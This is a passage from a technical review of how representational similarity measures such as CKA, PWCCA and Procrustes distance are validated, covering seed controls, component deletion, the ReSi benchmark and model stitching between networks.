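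PWCCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the layer 7s of two networks with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA rated the two layer 7s as closer to each other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of their own networks. The Procrustes distance rated them as closer to each other only than to layers at least four or five away in their own networks.

Ding and colleagues think that random initialization leaves noise mostly in unimportant, low-variance directions, which CCA weights too heavily. This noise carries over between layers of the same network but differs between networks.

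This also means PWCCA could be detecting a real similarity. Layer 8 computes its activations from those of layer 7, so the two share details that no other network has. Layer matching avoids this problem because all the candidates come from the other network. A measure could therefore do well at layer matching on Transformers, as PWCCA did, and still fail the BERT test.

To rely less on intuition, Ding and colleagues compared the measures with probing accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier performs using only one layer's activations. Probing accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed. Using 120 representations from ten BERT models, they checked whether layers that differed more in probing accuracy were also further apart under each measure. The rank correlations on two language tasks were 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA, 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes, and 0.76 and 0.83 for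 PWCCA. PWCCA came last, but by much less than its failure on the layer 7s suggests. CKA has the opposite weakness and does not detect the deletion of most of a layer's components, as the next section describes.

### A known network in place of a brain

Neuroscientists rank artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings, and sometimes conclude that the brain has the same kind of architecture as the best-matching network. Nobody can check this conclusion directly. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an artificial network and tested whether the usual scores would identify its architecture.

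Han and colleagues compared six candidates: the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Each was also used as the target in turn. The correct candidate was a copy of the target trained from a different seed, except for the MLP-Mixer, whose copy had the same weights. To imitate the limited coverage of electrodes, they sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and scored each candidate by its best layer.

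The first score used linear regression to predict each target unit from the candidate's activations, then took the median correlation. The correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but a different one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, CORnet-S scored highest on ResNet18's activations, so a neuroscientist with that result would have inferred recurrent connections in a system that has none.

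CKA scored the correct candidate highest every time, but some wrong candidates came close, even when the correct one had identical weights. Sampling units probably contributed to the narrow margins. Chun and colleagues showed that ordinary CKA can stay well below 1 for a perfect match if it uses only some of the units, and the margins grew when Han and colleagues included every unit.

The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the correct candidate stood out by taking the difference between its score and the average of the others, then dividing by the sum of the two. Photographs and synthetic objects gave clearer results than images of texture and noise, even in early layers, where neuroscientists often use such images. They attribute this to the realism of the images. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with about 3,000 in each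 of the other sets. For layers with an effective dimension of 50, CKA's chance level would be about 0.27 with 135 images and 0.02 with 3,000. The higher chance level alone would make the candidates harder to tell apart.

The brain's exact architecture will not be among the candidates, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the general type of architecture. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out the target's own architecture. CKA showed no significant difference between the two types for one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of a large vision transformer. For regression, the corresponding layer counts were three, six and one.

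In one of their comparisons, AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. This is directly relevant to seed pairs because it means that either two AlexNets have less in common than one would expect, or regression misses much of what they share.

### Real differences between seeds

Some seed pairs do differ in ways that matter. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on trick questions, where the two sentences use the same words but the second does not follow from the first. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" might be followed by "the actor thanked the judge".

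A measure that ignored the seed altogether would miss these differences between copies. Pairs of copies with a larger gap in accuracy on the trick questions tended to have less similar representations, even though the researchers measured similarity on ordinary sentences. The rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. PWCCA, which failed the BERT seed test, was therefore the best of the three at detecting a real difference between seeds. Its advantage did not carry over to harder cases. When both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, all three measures had correlations between 0.03 and 0.24 with accuracy on two other difficult language tests.

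Language models also differ across seeds in what they predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were during training. After an initial phase of near-uniform predictions, models from different seeds quickly become more alike, then diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, while the smaller ones do not reconverge at all. The models also agree more on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words.

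This makes a pair of small language models a doubtful positive control. The right amount of similarity may also depend on the training checkpoint and the text. The outputs alone don't show which layers differ, because some of the divergence could arise in the final step that turns activations into probabilities.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of four small language models trained from different seeds. The maps had the same overall shape, including a cluster that the paper calls the spacing fin, but the fin developed by ejecting tokens from the main body of the map in only two of the models. The paper notes a tension between wanting models to turn out the same and wanting a method that can detect meaningful differences between them. Whether two seeds count as a match can depend on how detailed the claim of similarity is.

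### Matching dynamics with different geometry

Networks can also solve a task in the same way but arrange their activations differently. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step. They combined four architectures, two nonlinear functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes and four regularisation strengths. They used 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations, giving 2,880 networks per task.

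In one task, a network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. SVCCA grouped the trained networks by architecture and by nonlinear function, and CKA gave similar results. By these measures, the networks solved the task in different ways.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then looked for fixed points, states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones between them that steered the state towards the right memory. They turned each network into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. These graphs were very similar across all the architectures. The fixed points also showed no systematic differences in a second task, generating waves of a given frequency. In a third task, adding up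 one of two noisy signals, they varied somewhat with the nonlinear function.

The researchers could only compare graphs between networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the exceptions, which were less than 10 percent in the memory task. This makes the agreement look slightly better than it was. The differences in geometry that the study reports are between architectures and nonlinear functions, so they don't show that seeds change the geometry. The study does show that networks can have the same computational structure without the geometric similarity that SVCCA and CKA measure.

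SVCCA also distinguished poorly between trained and untrained networks. On the adding task, SVCCA similarity was higher between trained and untrained ReLU networks than between either group and the tanh networks.

### What a correct match establishes

Layer matching accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If the corresponding layers of two networks had a CKA of 0.02 and all other pairs had 0.01, accuracy would be 100 percent, the same as with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The 99.3 percent accuracy for linear CKA therefore doesn't measure how much networks trained from different seeds have in common.

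Kornblith and colleagues provide better evidence about how much two seeds share. They found that agreement was mostly limited to the principal components with the largest variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the seeds shared about ten such directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This helps reconcile CKA with the results of Wang and colleagues, because CKA gives most weight to the few high-variance directions that seeds share, while the subspace match requires almost everything in a unit to have a counterpart.

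Layers can also match correctly even if the networks have learned nothing. Two untrained networks with the same architecture, if they are wide enough, arrange the inputs almost identically at the same depth and usually differently at different depths, so CKA should match their layers almost perfectly. Using layer matching as evidence about learning therefore requires testing it on untrained pairs too.

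This control also risks circular reasoning. Kornblith and colleagues credit CKA for matching the intuition that networks from different seeds should be similar. Researchers who choose CKA for this reason cannot then cite a high CKA between seeds as proof of the intuition. The reasoning is not entirely circular, because a method could hardly find the right layer 99 times in 100 unless the layers had something in common. But deciding whether the networks have learned the same thing requires independent evidence, for instance from their behaviour or from swapping parts between them.

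*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares language models trained from three seeds on 10 billion tokens each. It computes a table of CKA scores between layers for each seed, and the tables from different seeds have an average correlation above 0.99. This shows that the models change from layer to layer in much the same way. But if each table compares layers within a single model, as their description suggests, the correlation does not show that layer 5 of one model resembles layer 5 of another.

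Seed pairs are still useful if researchers measure how similar they are. *Lost but not erased* (2026) does this to test whether speech models that learn one language and then switch to another, like children adopted abroad, keep any trace of the first. The similarity between models trained only on the second language, from different seeds, is the highest one could expect after a complete switch. The second reference level is the similarity between native models of the first language and a model never trained on it. The study tests whether the switched models resemble the native models more than that. For some pairs of languages, the two reference levels were very close in the early layers, and the results there were too noisy to interpret.

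## Models and representations changed by a known amount

Researchers can't control exactly how much two networks trained from different seeds differ, but they can change something deliberately and check whether the similarity score responds as it should. They know exactly what changed if they edit a network's activations directly, but if they train networks under different conditions, they know only which networks should differ more.

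### Deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues took layers of a pretrained BERT model and removed principal components, starting with those of lowest variance. They then trained a probe on the remaining activations to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once a measure gave a larger distance between the original and reduced layers than between the original and the same layer of a BERT trained from another seed.

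In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore rated the damaged layer as closer to the original than another seed until only about 23 of its 768 components were left.

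The reason is how heavily CKA weights variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th component, and suppose the researcher keeps the $k$ largest. The scores between the original layer $X$ and the reduced copy $\hat X$ are then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \text{Procrustes distance}=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

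CKA weights each component by its squared variance, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. In the Procrustes distance it counts ten times as much, and in plain CCA both count the same.

Suppose a layer has 100 components, ten with a variance of 10 and ninety with a variance of 1. The ninety small components account for almost half the total variance, but deleting them all lowers CKA only to 0.96.

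| Components deleted | CKA (1 = match) | Procrustes distance (0 = match) | CCA, mean correlation (1 = match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The averages in the CCA column count each deleted direction as a correlation of 0. An average over only the surviving directions would stay at 1, because each matches itself perfectly, so CCA would not detect the deletion.

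Each measure's detection threshold also depends on how far apart it places two seeds. PWCCA places them very far apart, as the seed test showed, which should make a deletion harder to detect. It still detected the deletion first, so an easy threshold does not explain its sensitivity.

Ding and colleagues also ran a version of the test without thresholds. They took ten BERT models trained from different seeds, made 14 versions of each by deleting between 0 and 767 components, and checked whether versions that lost more probe accuracy were also further from the best version. Averaged over layers 8 to 12, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. CKA was therefore less sensitive than the other two in this test, but it still tracked the loss of accuracy fairly well.

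The ranking of the methods can change with the kind of deletion. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an experiment that deleted units, not principal components, from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and in which Procrustes and CKA tracked the change in function better than the CCA measures did. Deleting a unit usually removes a little of many components, including the large ones, so CKA's heavier weighting of large components is less of a handicap.

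### Edits that leave the function unchanged

A complementary test changes the activations without changing what the network computes. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output exactly the same. The variance of that unit's activation, however, increases by a factor of 100.

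*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows how far such reweighting can lower CKA. It constructs pairs of layers that an invertible linear map connects, and whose CKA is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

Two layers that contain the same two uncorrelated features also get this score if the first feature has $M$ times the variance of the second in one layer and $1/M$ times in the other. The score is 0.20 for $M=10$ and approaches 0 as $M$ grows. The paper proposes versions of CKA that remove the arbitrary scales before comparing the layers.

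Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers adding strong, task-irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations. If the original has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, or 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs' activations move together. Copy a centred representation $X$, leave a subset $S$ of the points where it is, and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. If $S$ contains a fraction $\rho$ of the points, then as $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

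$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\left[\lVert x\rVert^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective dimension of $X$. After a large shift, nearly all the variance in the copy comes from whether a point belongs to $S$. CKA then measures only how prominent that division was in the original.

Suppose the points form two classes of equal size, the squared length of each class's mean is 5 percent of the average squared length of a point, and $\gamma$ is 16. Moving the classes apart lowers CKA towards 0.2, even though the classes become easier to tell apart. Moving one typical point out of 10,000 far enough away lowers CKA to about 0.0004.

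Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output. They shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could label over 90 percent of the images correctly before and after the shift. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but the image had to move much further.

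They recommend using other measures alongside CKA, including the Procrustes distance. That would not help here. The same reasoning gives a limiting Procrustes distance of

$$2-2\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\left[\lVert x\rVert^2\right]}}$$

which is 1.55 for the two classes and 1.98 for the single point, close to the maximum of 2. A nearest-neighbour score would hardly change in either case, because most points keep the same neighbours.

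### Choosing the CKA in advance

Davari and colleagues went on to train networks to have whatever CKA they wanted. They worked with a network's CKA map, the table $M$ of CKA scores between all pairs of its layers, and continued training the network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\right).$$

The first term penalises any change in the network's outputs, and the second pulls the map towards a target. $\lambda$ was adjusted during training to keep the accuracy close to its original value.

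The original network classified 85.9 percent of the test images correctly. Maximising the CKA between all layers left its accuracy at 85.5 percent, and minimising it left accuracy at 85.4 percent. Networks optimised to produce CKA maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin had accuracies of 85.3 to 85.7 percent. The optimisation target didn't specify how to change the representations, but in the case examined, the network had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

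Earlier researchers had found large blocks of layers with very high CKA between them in wide and deep networks, and took them as a sign of how such networks organise their representations. Davari and colleagues changed wide ResNet-34 networks so that their CKA maps nearly matched a thin network's, which removed the blocks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

This shows that a wide network can perform well without the blocks, but not that the blocks were absent from the original networks or that CKA measured them wrongly. Later work traced the blocks to a few dominant inputs. Their dominance is a real property of the activations, but less interesting than a general similarity between layers.

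The same distinction applies to the other edits. Shifting and rescaling the representations does change their geometry, and a low CKA correctly reflects that change. But it would be wrong to conclude that the networks work differently. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They are more worried about comparisons between downloaded models whose training the researcher did not control.

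### Different features with the same geometry

The opposite error is to infer similar processing from similar geometry. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this with networks they had forced to use different features. Their version of representational similarity analysis compares the rank order of the distances between inputs.

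One image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. Others were trained on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the class. The latter classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on the pixel alone.

In one condition, the experimenters chose the ten pixel positions so that classes the normal network represented as similar got pixels that were close together. The rank correlation between the pixel distances and the distances between the network's class representations was above 0.9. In the other conditions, they chose positions for which this correlation was near zero or negative.

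On images with the pixel, the network from the first condition was about as similar to the normal network as a second normal network would be. The networks from the other conditions scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all of them scored low.

Changing the test images exposed the false match. A shuffled control would not have exposed it, because the agreement depends on which inputs correspond. Regressing out the raw pixels would have helped little, since one pixel contributes almost nothing to the similarity of two photographs.

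Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with brain recordings in place of the normal network. A network that relied on a small patch, placed to mimic the distances between categories in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images.

Natural confounds may rarely line up so neatly with the distances in a brain, so the last experiment placed the pixels according to an ordinary category hierarchy instead of fitting their positions to a recording. It used images from six categories, with the pixels for living things on one side, those for objects on the other, and those for faces near other faces. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human brain data as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels did worse. Six categories have only 15 distances between them, so a few large gaps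 may determine most of the correlation.

The researchers acknowledge that these experiments do not show that confounds explain any published match between networks and brains. They also note that some philosophers hold that a representation is its pattern of internal similarities. On that view, the pixel network and the normal one represent the images alike, but only when the images contain the pixel.

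### Groups of models in ReSi

Changing how a network trains gives less exact control than editing its activations, but it produces differences closer to those that researchers want to detect. ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, takes this approach with 14 architectures: seven image classifiers, three language models, and four graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It uses two image, two text and three graph datasets.

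The 24 measures include CKA, Procrustes distances, SVCCA, PWCCA, representational similarity analysis and several comparisons of nearest neighbours. Some others compare the topology of the two representations or a single summary statistic from each.

Three of the six tests use groups of five models. The models in a group differ only in their random seed and in what that seed affects, such as which labels are random. The researchers trained up to five groups per test, checked how the models behaved, and kept only groups whose accuracies differed clearly.

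| Test | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0, 50 or 75% of labels redrawn | 0, 75 or 100% replaced by meaningless labels (one model only 0 or 100%) | 0, 25 or 100% of labels replaced |
| Shortcuts | Coloured dot that gives away the class in 0, 75 or 100% of images | Added token that gives away the label at the lowest rate or one of the two highest | Label code added to each node, correct for 0, 50 or 100% of nodes |
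| Augmentation | Three strengths of added noise | 0 or 100% of words altered, in one case also 25% | 0, 20 or 80% of links dropped at each pass through the data |

For the shortcut test, the researchers measured similarity on images where the shortcut, a coloured dot, had a random colour. A network that relied on the dot would group these images by dot colour, while one that ignored it would group them by content.

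To score how well a measure separates the groups, Klabunde and colleagues rank all pairs of models from most to least similar and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair.

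With three groups of five models, a random ranking scores about 0.29, because 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group. With two groups of five, it scores about 0.44.

The remaining three tests don't use groups. Two correlate similarity with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions, across the 45 pairs formed from ten seeds. The third checks whether layers of one network become less similar as they get further apart. For layers $i\le j<k\le l$, the outer pair $(i,l)$ should never be more similar than the inner pair $(j,k)$.

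### What the group scores reward

No measure did well everywhere. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for graph networks. The best measure overall for image classifiers was a nearest-neighbour score, which divides the number of neighbours a point has in both representations by the number it has in either. Neighbour-based scores also did well on graph networks. The Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, while SVCCA and representational similarity analysis did not stand out.

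The detailed scores vary even more. The results below are for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18 on a 100-class part of ImageNet.

| Measure | Random labels: BERT | Random labels: ResNet18 | Shortcuts: BERT | Shortcuts: ResNet18 | Augmentation: BERT | Augmentation: ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
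| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Concentricity difference | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Random ranking | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

CKA separated the ResNet18 models perfectly by how much they had relied on the coloured dot, but its score of 0.38 for BERT is only a little above chance. The BERT models clearly differed in behaviour, relying on the shortcut to different degrees. The score may be low because the researchers fine-tuned BERT from several pretrained versions with different seeds, and differences left over from pretraining may be larger than those the shortcut caused. The researchers trained the ResNets from scratch, so the shortcut could affect everything those models learned.

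The concentricity difference reduces each network to one number, the average cosine similarity between an input's activations and the mean activation, and compares the two numbers. It ignores which inputs correspond, so shuffling the rows of one representation would not change it. It would therefore fail a shuffled control for shared structure, but it scored 0.96 on BERT's random-label test, where CKA scored 0.59. Comparing the lengths of the mean activations, which is equally simple, separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly.

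A high score in these tests therefore shows that a measure can distinguish training conditions, but the measure may be detecting any effect of the training, including a change in the overall size of the activations. In Klabunde and colleagues' random-label test on BERT, the Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the representations were first scaled to the same size and 0.86 when they were not.

A low score is also ambiguous, because models in the same group may not be alike. In the graph experiments, each seed had its own random labels. Two networks that memorised different labels probably don't arrange the inputs in the same way, and a sound measure should rate them as dissimilar. On one of the graph networks, 14 of the 24 measures scored between 0.42 and 0.46 on this test. These measures may all have failed, or the memorising networks may not have been similar to each other, as the test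 assumes.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns. They check accuracy to guard against training that had no effect, and excluded vision transformers from the augmentation test, for example, because of this check. The check also makes the benchmark easier, because it removes cases where training changed a network's representation but had little effect on its accuracy. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, where the researchers could link activations to the model's predictions.

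### Similarity and behaviour

Comparing scores with behaviour avoids assumptions about groups. Ding and colleagues used the same procedure for all their benchmarks.

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in seed, depth or some other respect.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference $A$.
3. For every other representation $B$, compute the difference in accuracy, $\lvert f(A)-f(B)\rvert$, and the distance $d(A,B)$ under each measure.
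4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

They chose the best model as the reference because a poor model can be far from good models and even further from other poor models that make different mistakes.

The probe accuracy test gave high correlations for representations from different layers of BERT, as the previous section described. On ResNet image classifiers, the same test gave correlations of only 0.36 to 0.51 for CKA and Procrustes. PWCCA could not be computed for the ResNets because their layers had more units than there were inputs.

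A harder test is whether similarity on ordinary inputs predicts performance on unusual ones. In the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT whose accuracy on trick questions varied widely, CKA's correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.66 in layer 7 but only 0.19 in the last layer, while PWCCA's fell only from 0.65 to 0.57. Fine-tuning probably concentrates the last layer's variance in the few directions that separate the answers, which would leave CKA least sensitive to the other directions.

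The measures did much worse on models that also differed in their pretraining seed.

| Test of unusual inputs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT, numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14, corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

On the numerical test, most layers showed no significant correlation for any measure, and Ding and colleagues conclude that none did better than chance. The average for corrupted photographs covers 19 kinds of corruption, and some of the individual correlations have the wrong sign. For changes in contrast, networks with more similar accuracy tended to be further apart, with a correlation of −0.23 for Procrustes and −0.15 for CKA. Ding and colleagues offer these cases as a challenge for future measures.

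The measures may not be the only reason for the failure. Accuracy varied less in these sets than on the trick questions, so there was less variation to predict. An accuracy gap is also a crude description of how differently two models behave, since both can be right 80 percent of the time but wrong about different inputs.

ReSi provides some evidence for this second explanation. For BERT on film reviews, Klabunde and colleagues found that CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with similarity in accuracy, but 0.48 with similarity in the predicted probabilities. For one graph network, the correlation was also higher with predicted probabilities (0.58) than with accuracy (0.27), but for ResNet18 it was slightly lower (0.30 compared with 0.36). The significance of these correlations is hard to judge because the 45 pairs were made from only ten models, so they are not independent.

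The evidence from behaviour also doesn't favour any measure by much. Ding and colleagues' average scores over all their language tests were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. They recommend Procrustes because it is never far behind the best measure.

### Newer benchmarks

Later studies have added other groupings, and the rankings have changed again. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well measures separate families of models. It reports d-prime, the difference between the average scores within and between families, divided by the scores' spread. Representational similarity analysis did best with 3.95, ahead of Procrustes with 3.03 and linear regression with 2.02. Its results in ReSi had been unremarkable.

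This grouping assumes that representations differ between model families and that a good measure should separate them. A researcher who believes that architectures converge on similar representations would expect a good measure to separate families less, so the same score could count for or against a measure.

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses ReSi's trained models and procedures to evaluate measures that compare whole networks instead of single layers. It again starts from the premise that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that what researchers choose to compare matters more than the measure they use. With Dujmović and colleagues' pixel networks, for example, removing one pixel from the test images changed the result from a near-perfect match to a poor one.

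Behavioural tests also cannot resolve every disagreement between measures. A benchmark based on behaviour would count a low CKA between the rescaled ReLU network and the original as an error, but a researcher studying the geometry of representations would want the measure to reflect the difference.

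## Stitching and other learned maps between models

Stitching uses a trained layer to join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. If the combined network performs well, the two networks may have something in common, or the joining layer may have learned to turn the sender's activations into something that the receiver happens to classify correctly.

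### The case for stitching

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. To join image classifiers, they used a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel values at each position in the image by the same matrix, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. To join transformers, they applied the same linear map to every token.

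Training only a joining layer was a compromise. Without that layer, even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would not fit together. Retraining all of the receiver's layers allows too much, because the combined network can then perform equally well whether the sender is trained or untrained.

When early layers were swapped between networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. It fell by at most 5 points when one network was trained with labels and the other without, while CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Stitching can also show which of two representations is better. Early layers from a network trained on more data improved a network trained on less, whereas CKA could only show that the two differed. Units that contain only noise lower CKA, but a joining layer can give them zero weight.

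To check that good results did not come from the joining layer itself, Bansal and colleagues also stitched untrained early layers to a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained network supplied many layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using the same comparison to measure unwanted learning by the joining layer. It also shows that kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA, bounds the error after stitching. Similar geometry therefore guarantees that stitching works, although stitching can also work when the geometry differs.

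### How much a linear layer can do

The untrained sender controls for the possibility that the joining layer learns the task from nearly raw input. It does not test what the layer can do when the sender has already separated the classes.

Suppose the sender's activations form $K$ tight clusters, one per class, with centres $m_1,\dots,m_K$, and that no centre is a weighted sum of the others. For each class, pick any activation $t_k$ that the receiver assigns to class $k$. Let $M$ and $T$ be the matrices with these vectors as columns. The linear map

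$$s=T\,(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}$$

then satisfies $s\,m_k=t_k$ for every class. If the clusters are tight enough, the stitched network classifies every input correctly, whatever the sender based its clusters on. All it needs from the receiver is one suitable activation per class.

A 1×1 convolution has less freedom, since it uses the same matrix at every position, but it still has many weights. In a standard ResNet-18 it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 near the input and 512 × 512 = 262,144 near the output, while CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

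Suppose the joining layer $s$ feeds directly into the receiver's final classifier, whose weight matrix $W$ has $K$ rows and rank $K$. For any matrix $P$ of the right shape, setting $s=W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}P$ gives $Ws=P$, so the stitched network can compute any linear function of the sender's activations. Stitching at this point is therefore the same as training a linear classifier on the sender. The receiver makes no difference, so high accuracy is evidence only about the sender.

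### Layers at the wrong depth

Bansal and colleagues joined only layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched each block of the sender into each block of the receiver.

They expected a layer to fit one or two layers at a similar depth, but accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the length of each network. If the sender has $I$ layers and the receiver $J$, layer $i$ could replace layer $j$ whenever $j/J\le i/I$. Even the output of the sender's last block could replace that of the receiver's first block, although nearly all of the receiver's layers then processed it again.

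Untrained networks gave low accuracy except when they contributed only a few layers, so the joining layer passed the capacity control. But it still made very different layers appear interchangeable.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might keep far more detail about the image than people assume, so that the joining layer can recover what an early layer would have provided. Or the joining layer might "hack" the receiver with unnatural activations that lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they trained another joining layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations. The label-trained layer's output was usually further from those activations than the new layer's, as the hacking hypothesis predicts, but the gap was not the many orders of magnitude they had hoped to see, and they left the question open.

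Balogh and Jelasity got a clearer answer by training a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They then applied the detector to the joining layer's output. A detection score of 0.5 means that the stitched activations are indistinguishable from normal ones, and 1 means that the detector separates them perfectly. With joining layers trained on the labels, many scores were close to 1, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to the same layer.

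Every joining layer started as the best linear match to the receiver's own activations. When a network's layer is stitched to itself, that match is the identity map, which already gives full accuracy. Training still pushed the activations from some of these joining layers far outside the normal range.

### Matching activations directly

The obvious remedy is to stop after the first step. Direct matching chooses the joining layer that minimises

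$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert s(r(x))-A_{\le\ell}(x)\rVert$$

where $r(x)$ is the sender's activation and $A_{\le\ell}(x)$ is the receiver's own activation for the same input. This needs no labels, and least squares on 100 images is enough to solve it. The researcher can then score the pair by the remaining distance or by the accuracy of the stitched network.

Balogh and Jelasity compared both versions against label-trained stitching on the layer-matching test. They used the same ResNet-18 networks, on which CKA had found 96 percent of corresponding layers, and the same ViT-Ti networks, on which it had found 35 percent.

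| Joining layer | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The first two columns are more damaging for label-trained stitching, which often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Near-ties may explain part of this failure, because tiny differences decide the ranking if most combinations reach almost full accuracy. But a score close to its maximum for most pairs is of little use for comparing layers.

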